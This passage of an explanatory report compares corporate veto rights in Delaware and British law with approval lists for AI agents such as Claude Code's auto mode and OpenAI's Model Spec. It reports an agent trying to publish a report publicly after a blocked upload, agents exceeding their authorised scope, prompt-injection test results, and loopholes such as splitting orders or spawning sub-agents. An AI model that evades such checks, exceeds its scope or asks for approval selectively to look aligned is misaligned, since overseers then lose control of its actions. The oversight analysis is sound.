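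The fund had brought a facial challenge, a claim that a clause is invalid in every possible use. The bank replied that the vetoes could operate legitimately because they did not constrain the board when it agreed with Moelis. The court answered that nobody needs a veto when both sides agree, so Moelis would be constraining the board invalidly every time he enforced one (Jim Hamilton Blog, 2024). The same reasoning would apply to a single veto. The length of the list therefore mattered mainly to the second question, and the ruling gave drafters no target number.

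### The board's authority against freedom of contract

The best argument for the ruling is accountability. Shareholders can sue directors for breach of duty or vote them out, but they cannot vote out someone who holds a veto by contract. Shareholders also vote on charter amendments, whereas a board can sign a contract alone. If contracts could do everything that charters can, directors could give away much of their authority after the public had bought shares, without a shareholder vote.

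Laster also thought that vetoes change what directors propose. He imagined a controller who wants the company to hire one of his children as a senior executive. The directors know they will need his consent for many other things, so they give way unless the issue is serious enough to threaten their reputations or livelihoods. Aghion and Tirole warned of the same self-censorship among managers.

Moelis & Company argued the opposite in its *Appellant's Reply Brief* (2024). Its strongest point is that the line between internal and commercial contracts has no obvious basis in the statute. If a board may not abdicate its authority, it shouldn't matter whether it surrenders that authority to a shareholder or to a lender. The bank also disputed that its agreement was purely internal. Its managing directors had contributed the private business they had built in return for shares and these rights.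 The bargain made the IPO possible, and the bank disclosed the agreement before the public bought any shares.

The brief also called the fear that directors would be intimidated speculative, because the fund had produced no evidence that Moelis had ever enforced a veto or that any director had held back. Self-censorship would leave little such evidence, but the fund was asking the court to strike down the clauses for every situation, so it is reasonable to expect more than a plausible story.

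The bank seems to have had the better argument about its own flotation. Most or all of the invalid terms would have been valid in the charter, according to Goodwin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Governance Rights in Stockholder Agreement* (2024). Moelis had 96.8% of the votes and could easily have put them there. Investors in the flotation would have had the same rights and the same warning either way. The argument for the board is much stronger when directors sign such an agreement years later, when there are outside shareholders who never had a chance to refuse it.

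### A new statute and a reversal on appeal

Delaware's legislature added section 122(18) to the corporation law before the appeal was decided, and the section took effect on 1 August 2024. Potter Anderson's *Delaware Corporate Law 2024 Year in Review* describes it as a response to Moelis and two related cases. Despite section 141(a), a company may now agree with present or future shareholders not to take specified actions, or to take them only with someone's consent. The board decides the minimum the company must receive in return. The contract cannot contradict the charter, and the company cannot be held to a term that would be unlawful in the charter.

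The section leaves directors' duties in place, so a court can still ask whether the board acted loyally when it signed the contract or later complied with it. Duane Morris notes that lawyers are unsure how far these agreements can go, or what happens when one requires a director to breach those duties.

The change could also work against a venture investor. Suppose the example company's two common directors outvote the investor's director and sign a contract giving one founder a veto over the budget and senior appointments. Section 122(18) does not require a shareholder vote for this, and the NVCA veto list would not generally stop it, so the investor might have to sue the directors for unfairness. To prevent this, an investor could add contracts with insiders to the veto list.

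The legislature excluded lawsuits already under way, so the Moelis appeal continued under the old law. On 20 January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling in an opinion by Justice Traynor (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). The fund lost because it had sued too late. Under the doctrine of laches, a court can refuse to hear a claim after an unreasonable delay, but this defence does not save a void act.

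The Supreme Court therefore had to decide whether the vetoes were void or only voidable. In *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, according to O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), the test was whether the company had any lawful way to achieve the same result. It could have done so by amending its charter, so the vetoes were voidable. The fund's claim arose when the agreement was signed in 2014, but the fund waited about nine years to sue, longer than the three-year limit that courts use as a guide. The reversal also cancelled a $6 million award for the fund's legal fees.

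The Supreme Court did not decide whether the 18 vetoes were valid, so it neither endorsed nor rejected Laster's two questions. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026) predicts that facial challenges will become harder in practice. The bank had argued in its brief that a shareholder could still challenge a particular use of a veto when it happened. Such a case would give a court real facts to consider, but it would not help if directors gave in before anyone used the veto.

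### What a British company cannot promise

The House of Lords set a separate limit on contractual vetoes in British law in *Russell v Northern Bank Development Corporation* (1992). Tyrone Brick, a company in Northern Ireland, had issued 120 shares to a bank and 20 to each of four executives, including Russell. The shareholders and the company agreed in writing that it would create no new share capital without every party's consent. When the board later proposed to increase the capital from £1,000 to £4 million, Russell went to court to uphold the agreement.

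Lord Jauncey held that the company's own promise was unenforceable, because a company cannot contract out of its statutory power to change its capital. He separated it from the other shareholders' promises, which Russell could enforce because shareholders may agree among themselves how to vote.

The decision protects the shareholders' power to change the company's constitution, whereas Moelis was about the directors' power to manage. An investor in Britain can still get a veto over a listed change by having every shareholder promise to vote against it unless the investor consents. Those promises do not bind anyone who buys shares without signing the agreement, so shareholders' agreements commonly require new shareholders to sign up to the same terms.

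### Sorting one list three ways

The table sorts ten vetoes that a minority owner might want. The last column shows whether each veto restricts a decision that a Delaware board could normally make without shareholder approval, and so adds to the kind of restraint that concerned Laster. It does not predict whether the veto would be valid alone, because Laster judged Moelis's list as a whole.

| Veto over | Accounting | European merger control | Could the board normally decide alone? |
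|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the charter | Protective | Ordinary protection | No |
| Selling or winding up the company | Protective | Ordinary protection | No |
| Issuing shares | Protective | Ordinary protection | Yes, if the charter has authorised them |
| Borrowing outside the ordinary business | Protective | Unlikely to confer control | Yes |
| Contracts with the majority owner | Protective | Unlikely to confer control | Yes |
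| Dividends | Protective if exceptional, otherwise possibly participating | Unlikely to confer control | Yes |
| Investments of a size the business makes every year | Participating | Often joint control | Yes |
| A detailed business plan | Participating | Joint control | Yes |
| The annual budget | Participating | Joint control | Yes |
| Appointing the chief executive | Participating | Joint control | Yes |

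Accounting and merger control rules treat most of the list alike because both depend on who influences the ordinary business. Under both, the NVCA list would usually count as protection for an investment, although a low debt threshold could change the accounting result. The result may also be different if the investor's director can veto the budget, because both sets of rules cover an owner's powers regardless of which document contains them.

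The test in the 2024 Delaware ruling, whether the vetoes strip the board of its authority, can give a different result from accounting rules and European merger law. Suppose a contract contains only three vetoes, over charter changes, new shares and the annual budget. The budget veto could be enough to stop the majority owner consolidating the company and to give the minority owner joint control under European law. The three vetoes are much less likely to fail Laster's test, since the directors could still choose executives, sign contracts and borrow. A long list of restrictions on borrowing, dividends, share issues and insider contracts might take away a large part of the board's work without changing the accounts or the merger analysis.

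The British rule is different again. The company's promise in *Russell* concerned new share capital, which accountants and the Commission consider a normal subject for a minority owner's veto. The decision does not prevent a British company from promising a partner that it will not adopt a budget without the partner's consent, even though a budget veto gives the partner far more influence over daily business.

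## How do approval lists for AI agents work at present, and how well?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as booking a flight, changing a program or sending an email, for a person or organisation called its principal. The principal has to decide which actions the agent may take without asking. The actions that need approval beforehand form an escalation list. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell agents for browsing and programming, have published a good deal about how their lists work.

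Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that in March 2026 the company's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked the user to approve every file it wrote and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) it ran. Since August, a second AI model has made most of those decisions by default for subscribers on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change with figures on how people respond to approval requests.

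### Agreeing on a scope

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, requires the agent and the user to share a clear "scope of autonomy". The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, how much time, money and data it may use, and when it must pause for approval. OpenAI suggests recording it in fixed fields, such as the allowed tools, the maximum cost and the latest time.

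In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an agent to book a business trip to London through a saved travel account. The agent replies with a list of terms to confirm, including a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit that the user hadn't mentioned. If the flights cost $1,900 and the hotel $2,000, the agent can't book $150 of airport transfers without going back to the user. It may not exceed the agreed scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest.

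In this example, the agent drafts much of its own list and the user checks it. This is convenient because few travellers would think to set a time limit, but a user in a hurry may accept a much higher budget than they would have chosen.

A product's design can also set an agent's scope. A programmer who switches on "auto-apply code" has authorised the agent to edit files directly. Some activities, including hacking, deception, acquiring resources and starting further agents, need explicit authorisation. If the agent delegates work, every sub-agent must keep to the same scope and obey any order to stop.

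The Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match it. OpenAI has also revised the document since October 2025, for example by adding principles for users under 18 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025).

### What the lists contain

While developing Operator, an early agent for using websites, OpenAI sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. Even a mistake that would only annoy the user, such as buying the wrong shoes, was enough for OpenAI to require safeguards for completing a purchase. Operator later became part of ChatGPT agent, which has also been discontinued. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* page directs users to its successor, ChatGPT Work.

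OpenAI currently gives developers similar advice, telling them to let users decide on purchases, on sending data, and on anything destructive or difficult to undo. OpenAI counts typing private details into a form as sending data, so an agent should ask before it enters a passport number, not just before it presses "submit".

Approval to visit a website is separate from approval to act there. ChatGPT's cloud browser may prompt users for both, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Notebookcheck reports that by default users must approve each new site. They can instead have ChatGPT check addresses itself, or they can allow all sites, a setting that OpenAI labels "not recommended". Users must still confirm each booking and payment.

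Agents may be barred from some actions even with the user's approval. According to one version of the guide to Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, users can approve a whole plan for the agent to carry out, but it must still ask before downloading a file or entering sensitive information. Anthropic does not let the agent make purchases, execute trades, create accounts or permanently delete files, so users must do these things themselves.

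Claude Code has a much longer list, because an agent can do damage in many more ways on a programmer's computer. The items below come from Anthropic's defaults for Claude Code's automatic mode. A repository is a project's store of code, and to "push" is to upload changes to it.

| Blocked by default | Allowed by default |
|---|---|
| Deleting a database or similar resource that Claude did not create in the session | Deleting the exact jobs that Claude created earlier in the session |
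| A force push, which can overwrite other people's changes | An ordinary push to the repository Claude is working in, with a few exceptions |
| Sending sensitive data to an outside address | Sending a credential to the service it belongs to |
| Putting new code into live use | Editing files in the working folder |
| Merging a proposed change that no human has approved | Creating a proposed change that matches the user's request |

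Many of these items depend on circumstances as well as the type of action. Deleting a job can be routine or forbidden depending on who created it, so a simple list of forbidden commands would block either too much or too little. The defaults also stop the agent from interfering with its own supervision, for example by sending keystrokes to its own interface or starting another agent that runs without approval or isolation.

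### Who decides whether an action needs approval?

Under the Model Spec, the model has to recognise when an action lies outside the agreed scope. In its developer guide, OpenAI tells developers to apply permission rules in their own software as well, because that software carries out whatever the model requests. It also warns that text on a web page cannot grant permission.

In Claude Code, the user chooses a mode, which sets how much the agent may do without a prompt:

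| Mode | What normally goes ahead without a prompt | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the working folder and running read-only commands | Claude Code asks the user |
| Accept edits | The same, plus edits and common file commands in the working folder | Claude Code asks the user |
| Plan | Research, but no changes to the project's code | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
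| Auto | Reading, edits in the working folder, and anything the second model passes | The second model blocks them |
| Don't ask | What Manual allows, plus actions the user approved in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few dangerous actions still prompt |

Users and administrators can add rules that allow, forbid or require a prompt for particular actions. A rule that forbids an action applies in every mode. In auto mode, Claude Code checks these rules first, then allows most reading and most edits in the working folder. It sends nearly everything else to the second model, a classifier that decides whether each action may proceed. Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions but normally withholds the contents of files and web pages, so hostile text in them can't mislead the classifier directly.

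The classifier also interprets what the user has said. "You can force-push" doesn't lift the block on force pushes, because the user must also name the branch. An approval normally covers a single action, while a prohibition lasts until the user lifts it. If the user says "wait until I review before deploying", deployment stays blocked even if Claude judges that the review has happened. But Claude Code doesn't store the instruction as a rule, and may lose it if it shortens the record of a long session. Anthropic therefore advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a rule instead.

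Employers can take some of these choices away from users. An administrator can switch auto mode off for a whole organisation. In ChatGPT, a user's settings for a connected app cannot override the employer's policies, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*.

The wording of a setting can overstate the control it provides. A developer who builds on Claude Code can mark a custom tool "always ask" so that no advance approval covers it. But Anthropic notes that in auto, plan or bypass mode, Claude Code can still approve a call to that tool before the developer's own approval step runs.

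The number of actions in a single request also matters. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model operate a computer by writing short programs, each of which can combine many clicks and keystrokes. Claude Code has a similar option, in which the classifier reviews the program once instead of reviewing each tool call inside it. Someone who approves such a program may be approving twenty actions, and has to read the code to find out what they are.

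### When nobody answers

Silence generally counts as a refusal in all these systems, whereas BioAmber could approve a disputed budget alone after 60 days. OpenAI's Model Spec requires every scope to have a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the agent must stop acting until the user confirms a new scope. In Claude Code's don't-ask mode, which suits unattended automated jobs, any action that would have needed an approval prompt fails. Claude Code also denies an action if the classifier gives no verdict on it.

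When the classifier blocks an action, Claude is told why and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If there is no user to ask, the action doesn't run but Claude keeps working.

This keeps one difficult step from ending a night's work, but the agent's next attempt may be worse than its first. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the second attempt.

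### Do people read the requests?

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. They may be clicking without reading, or nearly all the requests may be harmless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read some requests with care. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring another design, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they are better at spotting danger in plans.

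Many users have turned off some or all of the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Most of these rules seem to be very broad. Some allow any command, and many more allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files or send data. Claude Code now ignores these broad rules in auto mode.

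Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is better evidence of whether people notice danger. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The classifier then judged the same commands:

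| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. (Anthropic gives the totals and the figures of 800 and 6, and the other two are calculated from these.) Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. So if people review requests as these testers did, adding them as a second check stops very few additional dangerous commands.

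Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because the testers who got that far may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The drop also accounts for only a small part of the failure. If all the testers had kept up their early rate, they would have caught about 180 commands instead of 143 and still missed more than 800. OpenAI's Model Spec warns that constant requests over trivial actions can train users to confirm everything. That is a good reason to ask less often, but judging by these figures, shorter lists alone would not make people careful.

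The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, since the code wasn't theirs and a mistake wouldn't harm them. A developer whose own database is at risk might catch far more than 13.6%. Each prompt also showed a technical command, so the result may not apply to requests that are easy to understand, such as "Pay this hotel $900?"

### Is an automatic reviewer better?

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, because customers get more work out of an agent that doesn't stop to ask. The 89% figure also covers only dangerous commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%, so it matters how often the classifier blocks harmless commands. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included a block. It takes this as evidence that the classifier is working, but some of those blocks may have stopped harmless commands.

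Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

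These percentages can't be compared directly as rates for ordinary use, because the safety systems may flag different shares of manual and auto sessions. Suppose they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto sessions. Out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, about six manual and seven auto sessions would contain serious unintended harm, making auto mode look slightly worse. Users also choose their own mode, and those who approve each step by hand may be doing riskier work.

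Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% doesn't describe normal traffic.

Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or document. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each:

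| Agent | Attacks that succeeded with few or no checks | Attacks that succeeded with an automatic reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The test provides little evidence of how well the reviewer works for Claude, because almost no attacks were left for it to catch. It is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer, which prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test left out the protections in each company's own browser extension, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer afterwards.

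This is fairly good evidence that the classifier catches more of the plainly dangerous commands than a distracted person does, but much weaker evidence about harm in ordinary use. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Does the agent ask when it should?

An automatic reviewer or an attentive user can only judge what they are shown. None of Anthropic's figures measure whether a model stops to ask when its instructions are unclear, and some settings discourage asking. Auto mode, for example, encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, although Claude still asks if the user's request depends on an answer.

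Under OpenAI's Model Spec, an agent should assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions. But if the user's goals are unclear, it should avoid steps that would be hard to reverse if it has misunderstood. For example, when a user asks it to delete six months of old promotional emails, the preferred response is to offer to archive them instead, and to show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any.

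In 2026, developers reported agents acting outside the scope that their principals had authorised. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this behaviour in a model built to work alone for long periods. The company paused internal access to the model until it had added safeguards.

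## Which features of these lists would carry over to an AI agent?

Nobody can list in advance every action that an AI agent should submit for approval. Contract drafters have the same difficulty, and several researchers have used the drafters' experience to think about AI.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a contract with a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. Both are incomplete for similar reasons. The people who write them can't foresee every situation, considering more situations takes time, and some of what they want is too hard to describe or measure. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled to collect points and never finished the race.

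One idea, borrowed from Grossman and Hart, is to "sell the firm" to whoever makes the decisions that matter most. For an AI system, this would mean scoring it on something closer to what the owner ultimately cares about. For example, a company could judge a purchasing agent by late deliveries and returned goods as well as by the prices it gets.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main argument is about what contracts leave out. A worker paid for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase in her path, even if her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that a court or her employer would blame her for breaking it, and that she would blame herself. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. They conclude that AI systems need to learn to predict what a community would condemn, because no designer can list it all.

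Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, starts from agency law, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. Such a person must stay within the authority granted, interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. A general duty of loyalty covers what the instructions omit, so the principal doesn't have to prohibit each kind of abuse. Kolt thinks AI agents need something similar, but accepts that building loyalty into them is roughly the same problem as making AI do what people want.

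*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes something closer to a veto list, a "delegation envelope" of actions that an organisation authorises in advance. In the paper's example, an agent may rebook a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200, but must get approval for an international trip. The proposal is conceptual, and Armesto and Kolb have not tested it in a working system.

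These works draw mainly on general contract theory, agency law and computer access control, and much less on the drafting of protective provisions or reserved matters. Applying that drafting to an AI agent is therefore an extrapolation. The figures in the example below are invented.

### A threshold for a purchasing agent

Suppose a company's agent places 1,000 orders a month. Of these, 800 are for $500 or less and average $150. Another 180 are between $500 and $5,000 and average $1,500, and the remaining 20 are above $5,000 and average $12,000. The company could have someone approve every order, the 200 above $500, or only the 20 largest.

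Under the listing test, an action belongs on the list if *p* × *L* × *r* > *c*. Suppose 2% of orders are mistakes (*p*) and a mistake costs half the order's price (*L*), because the company can return or resell some of the goods. A careful reviewer stops 80% of mistakes (*r*). Each review costs $40 (*c*), which pays for 15 minutes of someone's time and the delay. For an order with price *V*, the test becomes

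0.02 × 0.5*V* × 0.8 > $40,

so an order is worth reviewing if it is above $5,000. The monthly totals show how much the choice of threshold matters:

| Orders reviewed | Reviews | Reviewer's time | Loss prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 250 hours | $5,040 | $40,000 | −$34,960 |
| Above $500 | 200 | 50 hours | $4,080 | $8,000 | −$3,920 |
| Above $5,000 | 20 | 5 hours | $1,920 | $800 | $1,120 |

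The table overstates the benefit of the longer lists because it assumes that the reviewer checks the last order as carefully as the first. Reviewing every order would take more hours than a full-time job. If a reviewer with 200 orders hurried and caught only half the mistakes, the reviews would prevent $1,200 of loss instead of $1,920 on the 20 largest orders, where the company most needs protection.

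The 2% figure is an average, and some kinds of order are riskier than others. With the same reviewer and the same cost, the threshold changes as follows:

| Kind of order | Chance of a mistake | Share of the price lost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | 50% | $5,000 |
| Non-refundable | 2% | 100% | $2,500 |
| From a new supplier | 10% | 50% | $1,000 |
| Repeat order under an approved contract | 0.2% | 50% | $50,000 |

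The company should count the resulting requests before it adopts all four thresholds. Suppose 25 of the 180 middle-sized orders are above one of the lower thresholds, and 10 of the 20 large ones are repeat orders below $50,000. The reviewer would then get 35 requests a month instead of 20, which is still manageable.

A new agent has no record from which to estimate *p*. The company could start by checking a random sample of orders of every size, and set its thresholds after counting the mistakes.

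### Three orders of $4,000

Suppose the agent needs $12,000 worth of laptops and places three $4,000 orders with one supplier. Each order is below the $5,000 threshold for review, so nobody reviews any of them. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem on a smaller scale. In its example, a purchasing agent makes three $90 purchases in a day. Each is within the agent's $100 limit, but together they break a $250 daily cap that no step in the system checks.

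The US Army's rule on *Use of the Government commercial purchase card* forbids cardholders to split a requirement into several purchases "merely to avoid" the rules for larger ones. Whether a purchase breaks this rule depends on the buyer's motive, which is hard to establish for an AI agent. For example, an agent might split an order for laptops because the supplier has only a few in stock each day.

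A rule that counts related orders together, as AWAC's charter did for large projects, works whatever the motive. If the company adds up all orders to the same supplier over 30 days, the laptop purchase goes like this:

| Order | Price | Running total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4,000 | $4,000 | The order goes ahead |
| Second | $4,000 | $8,000 | The agent must ask, and the reviewer sees both orders |
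| Third | $4,000 | $12,000 | The order goes ahead if the reviewer has approved the full $12,000 |

Counting by supplier can trigger pointless reviews, for example when thirty unrelated stationery orders at $200 each reach $6,000. The company can avoid this by approving a contract with the stationery firm once and not counting orders under it. Counting by supplier can also miss related purchases, since the agent could buy the laptops from three different shops. The company should therefore also add up the orders for each project, using project codes that its staff assign, because an agent that chose the codes could give each order a different one.

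Kurady and colleagues warn that a running total is only as accurate as its records, and that one business trading under two names can defeat it. A cap on the agent's total spending would limit the damage. This agent normally spends $630,000 a month, so a monthly cap of $700,000 would rarely interfere with its work.

A price can also rise after the check. In another of their examples, an insurer must refer any applicant with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. The system checks the file when it shows $210,000 of losses, but doesn't check again when a later document adds $75,000. Similarly, a $4,900 order could rise to $5,200 once the supplier adds delivery. The company's software should therefore compare the final price with the limit just before the agent commits to the order.

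### The other terms

A complete list for this agent might look like this:

| Term | Rule for the agent | Nearest equivalent in company practice |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Ask before an order above $5,000, or above the lower limits for new suppliers and non-refundable orders | The money limit in NVCA's debt clause |
| Related orders | Count orders for the same supplier or project over 30 days | AWAC's rule on related transactions |
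| Carve-out | Repeat orders under an approved contract need no consent up to $50,000 | NVCA's exemption for ordinary trade debts |
| Sub-agents | They may search and compare prices but not place orders or start further agents | NVCA's item on subsidiaries |
| No answer | The request lapses after two working days, except that the agent may repeat the last order for essential supplies once | A joint venture's carry-over budget |
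| Unlisted actions | Go ahead if undoing the action would cost under $100, and otherwise ask | None, since managers usually decide unlisted matters |
| Review date | All permissions end after three months unless the company renews them | The lapse of a venture investor's list |

The carve-out is the easiest term to abuse because whoever decides that an order is a "repeat" also decides whether anyone reviews it. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurance system that must send any file with three or more material exceptions to a senior person. Before the final check, several programs each remove one exception for a defensible reason, and the count falls from four to one. A company can reduce this risk by having its software compare each order with the approved contract instead of relying on the agent's description.

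The rule on sub-agents closes a similar loophole. Without it, the agent could start three copies of itself, each with its own $5,000 limit, and they could spend $15,000 on one project without asking. According to Kolt, agency law usually lets a person acting for someone else appoint a substitute only if the principal has agreed, or in an emergency when the principal can't be reached. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) sets out an authorisation system for AI agents that includes delegation limited to a fixed number of levels. The purchasing list allows one level and keeps a single spending total for the agent and all its sub-agents.

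If nobody answers an agent's request for approval, the agent should normally treat the request as refused, as today's products generally do. But a factory may have to stop work if it runs out of safety gloves, so an agent that bought 200 pairs last month could buy another 200 if nobody answers its request for 300. It could do this only once, so that a reviewer's long absence doesn't give it a permanent budget.

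The rule for unlisted actions differs most from company practice. Leaving unlisted decisions to managers helps preserve their initiative. An AI agent probably doesn't need that encouragement, so the principal can reserve more of these decisions and lose less by doing so. Suppose a supplier offers a 10% discount if the company will appear in its advertisements. No item on the list covers publicity, and withdrawing from an advertising campaign could cost far more than $100, so the agent has to ask.

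Asking about every unlisted action would be as impractical as reviewing every order. The $100 limit lets the agent request quotations, compare delivery dates and cancel a free booking without interrupting anyone. The agent still needs judgment to work out what an action would cost to undo, and the learned sense of unstated rules that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want would help with that.

The list also needs a review date because both the agent and its work will change. A new model may make fewer mistakes, or different ones, and the number of orders may double. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly warns that an agent handling personal data may keep acting as if a user's consent were still in force. A principal can rewrite an agent's list in an afternoon, whereas venture investors usually have to wait for the next financing to change a charter.

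### Who argues for a shorter list?

Investors and founders want different things, and each makes concessions in exchange for the other's. But a principal writes an AI agent's escalation list alone, so nobody on the other side will object that an item is unworkable or ask for a higher share price in return for accepting it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't think of people and machines as bargaining over rewards the way people bargain over contracts.

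This matters less if the principal alone bears the delay and effort of approvals. A shop owner who reviews her own agent's orders will soon notice if the list is too long. In a larger company, the finance director may write the list while the factory waits for parts, so the director has little reason to shorten it. The factory manager should therefore see the draft, and the company could check it against last month's orders to count how many would have needed approval.

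The lack of bargaining also changes which items belong on the list. Investors worry most about decisions where managers' interests differ from their own. Kolt argues that AI agents often fail through incompetence, although there is growing evidence that some systems pursue aims of their own. An agent may have no interest in enriching a relative but may be easy to fool with a false invoice. A principal who copied NVCA's items would therefore miss many of the likely mistakes. The format of a veto list carries over better than its contents. The purchasing list, for example, gives special treatment to new suppliers because the agent knows least about them.

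An agent with several principals again faces opposed interests. The finance director wants to spend less, while the factory manager wants parts quickly and might tell the agent to split an order to avoid the director's review. This closely resembles a joint venture, and the remedy is similar. The company has to say whose consent each action needs and what happens if the principals disagree.

*Overlaying Governance* includes approval by an agreed number of principals, such as two out of three. The number required affects how often the agent gets a timely answer. Suppose three managers would all approve an order, and each has an 80% chance of replying within a day, independently of the others. The agent gets consent within a day 51% of the time if all three must approve and 90% of the time if any two are enough, compared with 80% if it relies on one named manager.

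If one principal approves an action and another refuses it, the agent should not choose the answer it prefers. It could follow the stricter instruction until they settle the matter. Like a carry-over budget, this rule favours whoever wants less done, so it suits decisions about spending better than decisions about urgent repairs.

The other party to a transaction may also have a kind of veto. *Delegation Rights* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to agents that use people's online accounts. A company may have the right to use its account with a supplier, but the supplier may in practice decide, through its website, whether software can use it. An escalation list sets out what the agent may do for its principal, but it doesn't oblige anyone else to deal with the agent.

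### Without courts or a reputation

A manager who ignores a veto may face a lawsuit, dismissal or difficulty in raising money again. Kolt explains that such threats work poorly on AI agents because they don't by default value the money or freedom that fines and prison take away. Designers could make an agent care about its own money, but that would create the kind of conflict of interest that agency law tries to control. As a substitute for guilt, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building in a penalty whenever the system predicts that people would judge an action wrongful, though this depends on the system predicting correctly.

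A principal can avoid much of this problem by making a listed action impossible without consent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* describes fixed software gates around certain actions, with the agent free to reason about everything else. The purchasing company could give its agent a payment card that declines any charge above $5,000 without an approval code. An escalation list can be stronger than a charter in this respect, because the agent can't make the payment without the code, while managers can sign a forbidden loan and leave the investor to sue.

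Requiring approval for payments doesn't stop the agent from making promises. It could email a supplier to say the company will take 500 chairs, and the supplier might start making them. The company would also have to require approval for outgoing messages, or tell its suppliers that only a numbered purchase order commits it.

Someone also has to be accountable for the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation to include the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. A company can give an agent authority over orders, but it will probably want a named employee to remain accountable for them, because the employee can lose a bonus or a job.

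An agent might build something like a reputation from its record. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider whether a system's willingness to ask for human input could show that its aims match its owner's. A well-aligned system should lose less by asking, because people would overrule it less often. But they warn that a system could ask mostly about actions where the answer hardly matters and go ahead with the ones people would object to, so a high number of requests is weak evidence that its aims match.

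Random checks on orders that nobody reviewed are better evidence. If 2% of those orders are mistakes, a sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of containing at least one. Several clean samples in a row would give the company a reason to raise the threshold.

### Does the agent know that it has to ask?

Software can enforce a price limit because it only has to compare two numbers. Other rules depend on the agent noticing that an action is on the list. Companies can also overlook an item on their lists, but their lawyers usually look for missing consents before a large deal closes. Nobody does that for a small purchase such as an order of chairs.

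In *DEPUTYBENCH*, Zhao and Lin (2026) tested whether agents notice when a company's records forbid an action. They gave 12 models paired tasks in simulated companies. Both versions of a task had the same business goal, but the records permitted the action in one and forbade it in the other. In one pair, a supervisor asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The usual limit is 100,000, but a notice lowers it to 50,000. The notice is already in force in one version and takes effect later in the other, so the agent has to find the notice and check its date.

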